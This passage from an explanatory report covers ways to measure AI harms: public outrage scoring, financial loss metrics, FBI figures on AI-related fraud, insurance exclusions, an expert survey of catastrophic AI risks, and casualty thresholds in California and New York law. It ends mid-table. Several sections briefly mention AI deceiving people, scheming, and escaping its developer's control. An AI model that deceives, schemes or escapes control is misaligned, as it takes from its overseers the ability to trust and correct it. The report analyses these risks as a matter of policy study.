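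A rate would be more informative than a count, because the count could fall while the rate rose. For example, if developers had 300 active proposals in the first quarter and 150 in the second (both invented figures), opponents would have blocked or delayed 25% of them in the first quarter and 30% in the second.

The dollar figures measure the total value of the blocked and delayed projects, not harm to residents or even money that developers lost. A $2 billion data centre that opens three months late adds as much to the total as one that never opens, so an assessor would want to separate blocked projects from delayed ones.

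The blocked data centres have not been built, so there is no actual damage to compare with the outrage. Residents are reacting to harm they expect, and an assessor can check some of those expectations against existing data centres, for instance by measuring their water use and changes in local electricity bills. If the fears are accurate, the opposition prevented harm that a count of past damage would not include.

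### Should outrage influence priorities?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks governments should be wary of letting public alarm decide which risks they tackle first. In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein argued that people make predictable mistakes about risk, and that good policy will often follow evidence about costs and benefits instead of popular opinion. One mistake is to ignore probability when the outcome provokes strong feelings. Sunstein has cited a 2001 experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

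Mistakes like this can lead to more deaths when they affect spending. Suppose a city can use $5 million either to build barriers that would prevent ten deaths caused by human drivers, or to add monitoring that would prevent one death caused by a driverless taxi. If the city chooses the monitoring because residents are angrier about the taxis, nine more people will die. Sunstein accepts that fear is a harm, since frightened people suffer and change how they live, but accurate information may reduce it more cheaply than a new rule would.

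Slovic finds "wisdom as well as error" in the public's attitudes to risk. In his view, laypeople have a broader idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns experts' assessments usually omit. For example, a death count doesn't show whether the victims had a choice about the risk or whether a company lied about it.

Slovic also argues that counting deaths involves value judgements. Between 1950 and 1970, US coal mining became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per worker. The figure per ton suits someone who wants as few deaths as possible for the coal produced, while a miner's family would care more about the figure per worker. Experts who choose one of these measures are also deciding whose interests matter, even if they never discuss it.

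The two positions conflict less if an assessor separates beliefs about facts from views about what matters. Sunstein's position is stronger on how often a harm occurs, because public anger does not make a crash more likely. Slovic's is stronger on which losses to count, and the psychometric studies support it, since correcting laypeople's estimates of deaths would not have brought their judgements of risk into line with the experts'.

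Facts and values are harder to separate in practice. People who distrust a company for good reasons may also believe false stories about its products, and a resident may not know whether the distrust or the false beliefs came first. There is also a democratic objection to leaving the decision to experts, because residents have to live with the system and may want a say even if they accept every number in the assessment.

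### Scoring outrage, reporting it or leaving it out

An assessor has three options, which can lead to different decisions. In this invented example, a city compares two taxi services on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the worst plausible harm), weighting all attributes equally. The outrage score is the percentage of surveyed residents who are angry and want the service to stop.

| | Service G | Service H |
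|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50 | 20 |
| Privacy | 30 | 30 |
| Unequal treatment | 20 | 20 |
| **Total without outrage** | **100** | **70** |
| Outrage | 10 | 70 |
| **Total with outrage** | **110** | **140** |

If the city leaves outrage out, Service G looks worse because it injures more people. Scoring outrage like any other attribute makes Service H look worse, because it has 60 more points of outrage and only 30 fewer points of other harm. In general, Service H looks worse whenever a point of outrage counts for more than half as much as a point of safety.

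Reporting outrage beside the total would let the council see that Service H injures fewer people but has far more opponents, and ask why. Suppose the survey covered 1,000 residents, and each of the 700 angry ones gave a main reason for their anger.

| Main reason for anger at Service H | Residents | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|---|
| "The cars record our conversations." (They have no microphones.) | 280 | Show residents the hardware |
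| "One of them will hit somebody." | 140 | Check that the safety score covers it |
| "Nobody asked us." | 210 | Report a lack of consent |
| "I've stopped walking down that street." | 70 | Measure it as harm to the community |

The first reason is a factual mistake, because the microphones don't exist, and the second is already part of the safety score. Without those two groups, the outrage score for Service H falls from 70 to 28 and its total from 140 to 98. Service G would score at least 100 even if every complaint against it were mistaken, so it again looks worse than Service H. The original outrage score would have led the city to reject Service H, the safer service.

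Scoring outrage also gives companies an incentive to manipulate it. Service G could pay for a campaign against its rival, and Service H could improve its score with advertising without changing how its cars drive. But if the city ignores outrage, consulting residents won't improve either company's assessment, and the city may approve a service that protests later shut down.

Most assessments should therefore report outrage on a separate line, with the reasons behind it, and keep it out of the total. Any loss people actually suffer should still get a score. For the 70 residents who avoid the street, the city could measure how many walks they gave up or how much farther they now travel.

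The 210 residents who object that nobody asked them are harder to accommodate. Neither a lower injury rate nor a better privacy score would resolve their complaint. The city could make a public hearing a condition of any licence, for Service G as well as Service H, and hold it while residents can still change the routes or refuse the service.

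## Measuring financial harm

Financial harm can be hard to measure even though it has an obvious unit. One person's loss can be another's gain, and an average annual figure doesn't show whether a single loss could bankrupt a company. Some agencies also put a dollar value on preventing a death in order to compare harms, but that value is not money that someone has lost.

### Whose money is lost?

An assessor can count the losses of the operator, its customers, bystanders or the whole economy. In an invented example, a taxi company's billing software overcharges customers by $3 million in a year. The company refunds $300,000 to those who complain and keeps the rest. Its stalled cars also block delivery vans, so restaurants throw away $400,000 of spoiled food. The company spends another $200,000 repairing its cars.

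| | Company | Customers | Restaurants | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharges, after refunds | +$2,700,000 | −$2,700,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Spoiled food | $0 | $0 | −$400,000 | −$400,000 |
| Repairs | −$200,000 | $0 | $0 | −$200,000 |
| **Total** | **+$2,500,000** | **−$2,700,000** | **−$400,000** | **−$600,000** |

If the company lists only its own costs, it will record $300,000 in refunds and $200,000 in repairs. If it rates anything below $1 million a year as "low risk", the service will get that rating, although customers and restaurants lost $3.1 million. If the company refunded every customer, its recorded loss would rise to $3.2 million and the service would no longer be rated low risk, even though the customers would have their money back.

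The overcharges disappear from the total for everyone, because the company gained what the customers lost. That total is useful to an economist who wants to know whether society became poorer, but it doesn't show how much the customers lost. Assessors should report each group's losses separately, without subtracting other groups' gains.

Companies can also pass losses to each other. According to Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, contracts often cap what an AI vendor must pay, which leaves the company using the AI exposed to claims from third parties. If a vendor's contract has a $1 million cap and its software causes $10 million of claims, the vendor's assessment of its own losses would leave out $9 million.

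### Expected loss, value at risk and exceedance curves

To calculate the expected annual loss, an analyst multiplies each possible loss for the year by its probability and adds the results. Suppose System J causes 50 losses of $20,000 every year. System K has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and otherwise causes none. The expected annual loss is $1 million for both (50 × $20,000 and 1% × $100 million).

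Value at risk (VaR) describes the loss in a bad year rather than an average one. The 95% VaR is the smallest amount that the year's loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Analysts can choose other percentages, and the choice matters a lot here.

| Metric | System J | System K |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| 95% VaR | $1 million | $0 |
| 99% VaR | $1 million | $0 |
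| 99.5% VaR | $1 million | $100 million |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of years | $1 million | $20 million |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million | 0% | 1% |

Expected loss does not distinguish the systems. VaR at 95% and 99% does, but it makes System K look harmless because exactly 99% of its years have no loss. System K's VaR jumps from zero at 99% to $100 million at 99.5%. The average loss in the worst 5% of years (conditional value at risk) is less erratic. For System K, one in five of those years has a $100 million loss and the rest have none, so the average is $20 million.

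A loss-exceedance curve shows the probability that the year's loss will be greater than each possible amount. For System J, that probability is 100% for every amount below $1 million and zero from $1 million up. For System K, it is 1% for every amount below $100 million and zero from $100 million up. The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is $1 million for both systems. When a very large loss is possible, an assessor should report several points on the curve, including the chance of a loss that the operator could not pay.

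Suppose System K's operator has only $20 million. If the $100 million loss occurred, the operator would pay $20 million and go bankrupt. Its own expected loss is therefore $200,000 a year, and other people bear the remaining $800,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers mandatory insurance for advanced AI, argues that developers' incentives to take care are most distorted for catastrophic risks.

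The 1% is also hard to estimate because, as with fatal crashes, a clean record is weak evidence of low risk. System K has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a loss. For rare, severe events with little or no history, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. If the analyst can only narrow the chance to between 0.3% and 3%, the expected loss is between $300,000 and $3 million.

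### A value at risk for AI

Enríquez proposes an "AI value at risk" that combines five kinds of risk. The method uses FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a model that breaks a security risk into the frequency of attacks, the chance that they succeed and the losses that follow. The analyst assesses each kind of risk separately, then puts the results into one scenario.

| Kind of risk | What the analyst estimates | Where it enters the combined model |
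|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Likely fines, from the regulator's past behaviour and the company's compliance | Fines and judgments |
| Fairness | Likely fines for discrimination | Fines and judgments |
| Accuracy and robustness | How well the system performs, including under attack | Resistance to attack, and sometimes fines |
| Information security | Who might attack, how often and past which controls | The overall scenario |

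In the worked example, criminals tamper with the data behind an automated ranking system so that it favours men over women. Enríquez gives each input a lowest, most likely and highest value.

| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attackers' capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| System's resistance | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Lost productivity per successful attack | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
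| Chance that fines or judgments follow | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of fines or judgments | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

In FAIR, an attack succeeds when the attackers' capability exceeds the system's resistance, as it nearly always does with these inputs. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this 1,000 times. The average loss was $55,884 a year.

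A rough calculation by hand gives almost the same answer. Enríquez mentions a formula that averages the three values but counts the most likely one four times: (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. The formula gives 5.17 attacks a year, $4,167 of lost productivity per attack and $8,333 for a fine. With an 80% chance of a fine, each attack costs on average $4,167 + 0.8 × $8,333 = $10,833, or about $56,000 a year.

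The last step is the weakest. Enríquez considers the extremes of the simulation unstable, so discards the lowest and highest 10% of results and takes the 95th percentile of the rest, which is $81,589. But this is only the 86th percentile of all the results (10 + 0.95 × 80), so the simulated loss exceeded it in about 14% of years, not 5%. Even the untrimmed 90th percentile was higher, at $87,879. The same trimming would delete System K's $100 million loss.

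Averaging the estimated data-protection and fairness fines, as the model does, is also questionable. If one fine is $10,000 and the other is $6,000, the average is $8,000, but a company punished for both violations would pay $16,000.

Enríquez intends the example as a simple illustration, and its inputs are invented. Real inputs would be hard to find, especially for fairness, where Enríquez expects useful data only once national AI authorities start issuing fines. Fines and judgments make up about 62% of the expected loss in this example, but in another invented dataset in the same paper, fines are only 4% to 8% of the cost of each breach. An analyst without real data could justify either assumption, and the choice would largely determine how much privacy and fairness mattered in the result.

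The method makes each assumption visible, so others can challenge it. It also suits a company that wants to budget for its own losses. But if the system ranked jobseekers and the attack cost five women $20,000 each in lost pay, the model would reflect their $100,000 loss only through any fines or judgments that followed.

### Fines as a price for harm

An assessor can use fines to quickly express privacy and fairness harms in dollars, but the size of a fine depends on the regulator as well as the harm. For example, two taxi services in different countries could each have one leak of passengers' trip histories and receive different fines.

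| | Service L | Service M |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers affected | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of a fine | 50% | 5% |
| Size of the fine | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Expected fine | **$1 million** | **$10,000** |

Service M's leak exposes five times as many passengers but appears to be a hundredth as serious. If Service L's regulator lost half its inspectors and the chance of a fine fell to 25%, Service L's privacy risk would appear to halve without any benefit to its passengers.

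Fines can also lead an assessor to count the same harm twice. This happens if the assessor scores Service L's leak under privacy and then adds the $1 million expected fine to the service's financial losses. It also happens if the assessor counts a bank's unequal lending once as unequal treatment and again as a likely discrimination fine. The company loses the money, but the government gains it, so the fine is not an extra loss to society.

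Compensation transfers a loss from one party to another, so it should not be added to the total. If a leak costs passengers $500,000 and the company repays them $300,000, the total loss is still $500,000. The company bears $300,000 of it and the passengers bear $200,000. An assessor who adds the compensation to the original loss will count $300,000 twice and get $800,000.

In most assessments, fines belong on a separate line for the operator's costs, outside the total for harm. Managers can use that line to decide how much to set aside, while the privacy and fairness metrics measure harm to people.

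### Official figures on fraud involving AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives official figures for fraud and other online crime involving AI. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all complaints. The table shows some of the crime types, with averages calculated from the FBI's totals.

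| Complaints that refer to AI | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | $0 |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses. Extortion ranks second by number of complaints but causes little financial loss, because much of its damage is fear and humiliation, which belong under psychological harm. Ransomware attacks may have caused losses despite the zero recorded for them, because the FBI excludes lost business, time, wages and equipment from ransomware losses, and some victims report no amount.

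People aged 60 or over reported at least $352 million of the losses, or 39%, although they filed about 14% of the complaints. Losing $100,000 can be much worse for someone who has retired and can't earn it back. An assessor could show this by reporting losses as a share of each victim's savings as well as in dollars, though the FBI does not publish that share.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the figures, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure probably leaves out a lot, because many victims never report a fraud and, according to the FBI, many who do report an investment scam don't realise how far AI may be involved. Only about 7% of all investment fraud losses came from complaints that mentioned AI.

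But the figure could also include losses that AI didn't cause, so it isn't a strict minimum. IC3 labels a complaint "AI related" if it refers to AI, which could include a complaint from a victim who wrongly suspects a cloned voice. Some of the criminals would also have succeeded without AI. If a gang stole $10 million a year using handwritten messages and $12 million a year after it began using a chatbot, AI might be responsible for $2 million of the annual loss, but the whole $12 million could carry the label.

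The figures cannot yet show a trend, because the FBI's comparison tables have no AI category for 2023 or 2024. A rise in 2026 could come from more AI-enabled fraud or from victims becoming better at recognising AI. To tell which, investigators could check a random sample of all fraud complaints each year for evidence of AI, whether or not the victim mentioned it.

### How insurers price AI losses

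Insurers must price losses before they happen. In the simulated market of *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), the premium combines the expected loss, a charge for unusually bad years and a charge for expenses. Suppose an insurer covers all the losses of Systems J and K. It adds $200,000 to each system's expected loss for expenses, plus 5% of the difference between the worst year's loss and the average year's, because it has to keep the full difference available. Insuring System J would cost $1.2 million a year and insuring System K would cost $6.15 million, although their expected losses are the same.

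Premiums can therefore reveal a risk of very large losses, but they are a poor measure of harm because policies cover only part of the damage. If a policy has a $25,000 deductible per loss and a $10 million payment limit, the insurer would pay nothing for System J's 50 losses of $20,000. For System K, it would pay $10 million of the $100 million loss, or an expected $100,000 a year. A low premium could therefore reflect the deductible or the limit, even when the expected harm is large.

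Insurers can normally reduce the charge for bad years by covering many customers whose losses are independent. If 100 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $100 million in a given year, there is a 99.7% chance that no more than four will. But if all 100 rely on the same AI model and only a fault in that model can cause the loss, the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, even though its expected loss is still $100 million a year.

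In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this dependence on shared models the clearest new problem for insurers. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers might absorb one very large AI loss but cannot easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, also lists very large possible losses among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI.

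### Silent cover and exclusions

Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's findings that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent and "largely unpriced". Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the findings. Some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of an effort to sell new AI policies.

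Professional liability insurance covers claims over faulty services and advice. Between January 2025 and January 2026, insurers in this market moved from policies that didn't mention AI towards either explicit AI terms or complete exclusions, according to research by the broker Willis cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced three optional forms that exclude generative AI risks from general liability policies and became available in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the forms.

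| Form | What an insurer can exclude when it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate products liability cover |

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a cleaning robot that knocks someone over has created a "response". A separate exclusion from the insurer Berkley avoids that question because it excludes any use of AI, but it applies to other types of policy, such as those that protect company directors.

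Nobody yet knows how many insurers use Verisk's AI exclusion forms. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover for generative AI, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. But *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, July 2026) reports that a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms did not know how many had. It also quotes a lawyer who expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers may charge more for AI risk instead of excluding it.

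Even without an exclusion, older policies leave some losses uncovered. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains that product liability insurance may cover an injury caused by a driverless car, but not discrimination or purely financial losses caused by an algorithm. A bank whose algorithm unfairly refuses loans might therefore have no cover under such a policy.

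Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material. Three people independently classified each combination as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. The results describe what insurers say publicly, not what they pay. For example, if a product page said a policy covered AI "hallucination", the researchers classified that threat as covered without needing to see the contract. They acknowledge that a stricter standard of evidence would have produced far fewer covered threats.

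There is less evidence on actual claims. In a 2026 survey by Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. Each professional may have dozens of clients, so the survey doesn't show what share of companies had a loss. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI hardly appear. Insurers therefore have little data for pricing the AI-related losses of a bank or a taxi company.

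When an insurer excludes AI, the possible losses stay the same but someone else has to pay them. Suppose System K's operator has $20 million of its own and a policy that pays up to $50 million. A $100 million loss would leave $30 million of the victims' losses unpaid. If the insurer excludes AI, the unpaid amount rises to $80 million. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the victims' share rises from $300,000 to $800,000.

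## Converting different harms into common levels or money

An assessor who has measured injuries, data leaks, unequal treatment and financial losses separately ends up with results in several units. Assessors commonly compare such results by placing every kind of harm on the same ordered levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", or by expressing every harm in money. Both methods require deciding how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. This exchange rate is visible when harms are expressed in money but easy to miss in a table of levels.

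### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a table of levels to compare 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository. They surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

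For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

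The researchers adapted the levels from CSET's framework and Mylius's harm scale. The levels cover the same ten areas of harm as the early version of the MIT tracker, and four of those areas appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
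| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
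| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
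|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

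With pragmatic mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Every risk had at least a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

### Reading the 10% figures

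The percentages are averages of experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. Some participants nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 participants rated each risk. The researchers found their results broadly consistent with forecasts from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is a loose check, since 2% and 20% are an order of magnitude apart.

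The 18 results also can't be combined into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one event could count as two catastrophes. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The experts did not estimate the combined chance.

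The order of priorities was different when the researchers asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th by severity.

Part of the gap between severity ratings and top concerns may arise because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose any risk as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale does not fully capture. Psychological harm is a plausible example, because their definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the scale's ten areas covers either directly. The scale also has no area for harm to AI systems, so they caution against concluding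 from the low ratings for AI welfare that experts consider it unimportant.

### The exchange rates in the severity scale

Dividing the smallest financial loss at a level by the smallest number of casualties at the same level gives an implied exchange rate.

| Level | Smallest number of people | Smallest financial loss | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 casualty | $1 million | $1 million |
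| Severe | About 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

A death therefore counts for a tenth as much money at the catastrophic level as at the severe level. The catastrophic rate would have been $10,000 a death if the researchers had kept their original financial minimum of $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because estimates of current damage from some risks already exceeded $10 billion a year, and other work on global catastrophes tended to start at $100 billion or more. Both reasons concern financial losses, so the table implies a value of $100,000 a death at the catastrophic level without anyone having had to decide that a life was worth that amount.

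The same calculation for privacy gives $1,000 per person affected by a breach at the substantial level, which begins just above 1,000 people, and $100 per person at the severe level, which begins just above 1 million. On this scale, one death is as bad as exposing the data of 1,000 people at the substantial level or 10,000 at the severe level.

These rates use the bottom of each level, but the levels are very wide. The "severe" level includes disasters that kill from 100 to 1 million people and losses from $100 million to $10 billion, so the implied value of a death could be anywhere from $100 to $100 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms described at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and say that fixing this would take a separate study.

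At the low rate used at the top of the scale, a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe, just as a million deaths does. A 10% chance of catastrophe therefore does not mean a 10% chance of a million deaths. One participant thought that even with pragmatic mitigations, it would be hard to keep the harm from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. If experts add up losses over the whole period, that harm reaches $100 billion in five years without mass deaths. The researchers note that experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it was easy to quantify.

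### The value of a statistical life

US agencies convert deaths into money using an official figure called the value of a statistical life. The current figure for transport is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes.

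The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose a safety improvement lowers the chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and each would pay $142 for it. Together they would pay $14.2 million for an improvement that prevents one death on average. Economists call the life saved "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose death would be prevented. The figure does not measure what someone would accept in return for being killed, or what a court would award to a family.

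Economists estimate the monetary value of reducing the risk of death partly from people's choices. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that avoiding injury and death is a significant factor when people choose jobs and buy products. If two jobs are otherwise alike, but one has an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more a year, workers who take the riskier job are accepting $14.2 million per expected death ($1,420 × 10,000). Researchers have to separate extra pay for danger from extra pay for skill or night shifts. A worker's choice also reveals little about how much they value safety if they don't know the danger or have no other job offer.

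The official US figure of $14.2 million per death is about 14 times the rate per death at the bottom of the Delphi scale's severe level and 142 times the rate at the bottom of its catastrophic level. At the US figure, 1 million deaths would equal $14.2 trillion, and a $100 billion loss would equal about 7,000 deaths. The comparison is imperfect because the Delphi study covers the whole world, and people with lower incomes can pay less for safety. The US figure is also based on small risks, and people may think differently about a disaster that kills a million. But even a tenth of the US figure, $1.42 million, is higher than both Delphi rates.

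An official rate still depends on policy choices. The department's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes, so an assessor who copies an old figure will undervalue safety. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued preventing a child's death at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. For a product that endangers toddlers, the estimated cost of deaths is therefore half what it would have been a year earlier, although the product is equally dangerous.

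### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Laws on advanced AI also set thresholds for casualties alongside thresholds in money. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition, given in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

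Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives an implied rate of $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the number at 100 people, which implied a rate of $10 million.

New York made a similar change. Its RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended version has the same thresholds as California's law and does not count falls in share prices as property damage (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A model that caused a $200 billion fall in the stock market without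 destroying anything would therefore not meet the threshold, although the same event could count as a catastrophic financial loss on the Delphi scale.

These laws have other thresholds besides the 50-person one in their definition of "catastrophic risk". Developers must also report a loss of control that injures even one person, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instead defines a "serious incident" to include the death of one person or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition uses no dollar figures or head counts, so it implies no price for a life. A breach of rights counts by itself, without conversion. But companies and regulators have to decide what "serious"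 means in each case.

Companies also set thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety policy, under which harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the implied rate is $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address newer legal requirements, still uses the term, including risks of severe harm in its definition of systemic risk.

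*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) defines severe harm as more than $1 billion of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The outside reviewers set these thresholds because Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm in its safety case, a structured argument that an AI model is safe enough. Treating these thresholds as equivalent implies $10 million per death, but only $500,000 per casualty if "thousands" starts at 2,000. Separating deaths from other casualties is an improvement on the California and New York laws, which count a serious injury the same as a death.

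The table shows how three invented events would fare under different thresholds. In each, a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

| Event | California and New York thresholds | OpenAI's "severe harm" | Level on the Delphi scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack kills 60 people | Met | Not met | Substantial |
| A cyberattack destroys $50 billion of property and hurts nobody | Met | Not met | In the gap between severe and catastrophic |
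| Faulty decisions kill 5,000 people in 5,000 separate incidents | Not met | Met | Severe |

A developer could truthfully report that the first event caused no severe harm, although California would classify it as catastrophic. The third event kills far more people but does not meet the state thresholds, which apply to single incidents. The researchers created the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion on the Delphi scale when they raised the financial minimum for a catastrophe.

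Legislators use these thresholds to decide which companies have to act, not to put a price on a life, and they probably prefer round numbers. But the thresholds also determine which events get the same treatment, so it matters who sets them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that elected representatives and regulators should decide how many deaths are acceptable, and that AI companies have taken over this role because governments have not agreed on limits. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who thought that in a democracy, the technical expert's job ends with estimating the risk.

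Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the state laws, because legislators chose the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But SB 53 leaves each large developer to decide which test results show that a model could cause such harm, so a company can still strongly influence when the law's definition matters in practice.

### Why multiplying levels misranks risks

Many organisations combine levels in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. They often number the levels and multiply the two numbers to get a score. This is a mistake because, as on the scale for privacy harms, the numbers only rank the levels. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, points to a matrix in UK aviation guidance whose scores imply that a "remote" but "hazardous" event is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" but "major" one.

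Suppose a taxi company uses the Delphi scale's financial levels for severity, numbered 1 to 5. For likelihood, level 2 means a 1% to 5% chance this year and level 5 means more than 50%.

| | Billing errors | Hack of every car in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 60% (level 5) | 3% (level 2) |
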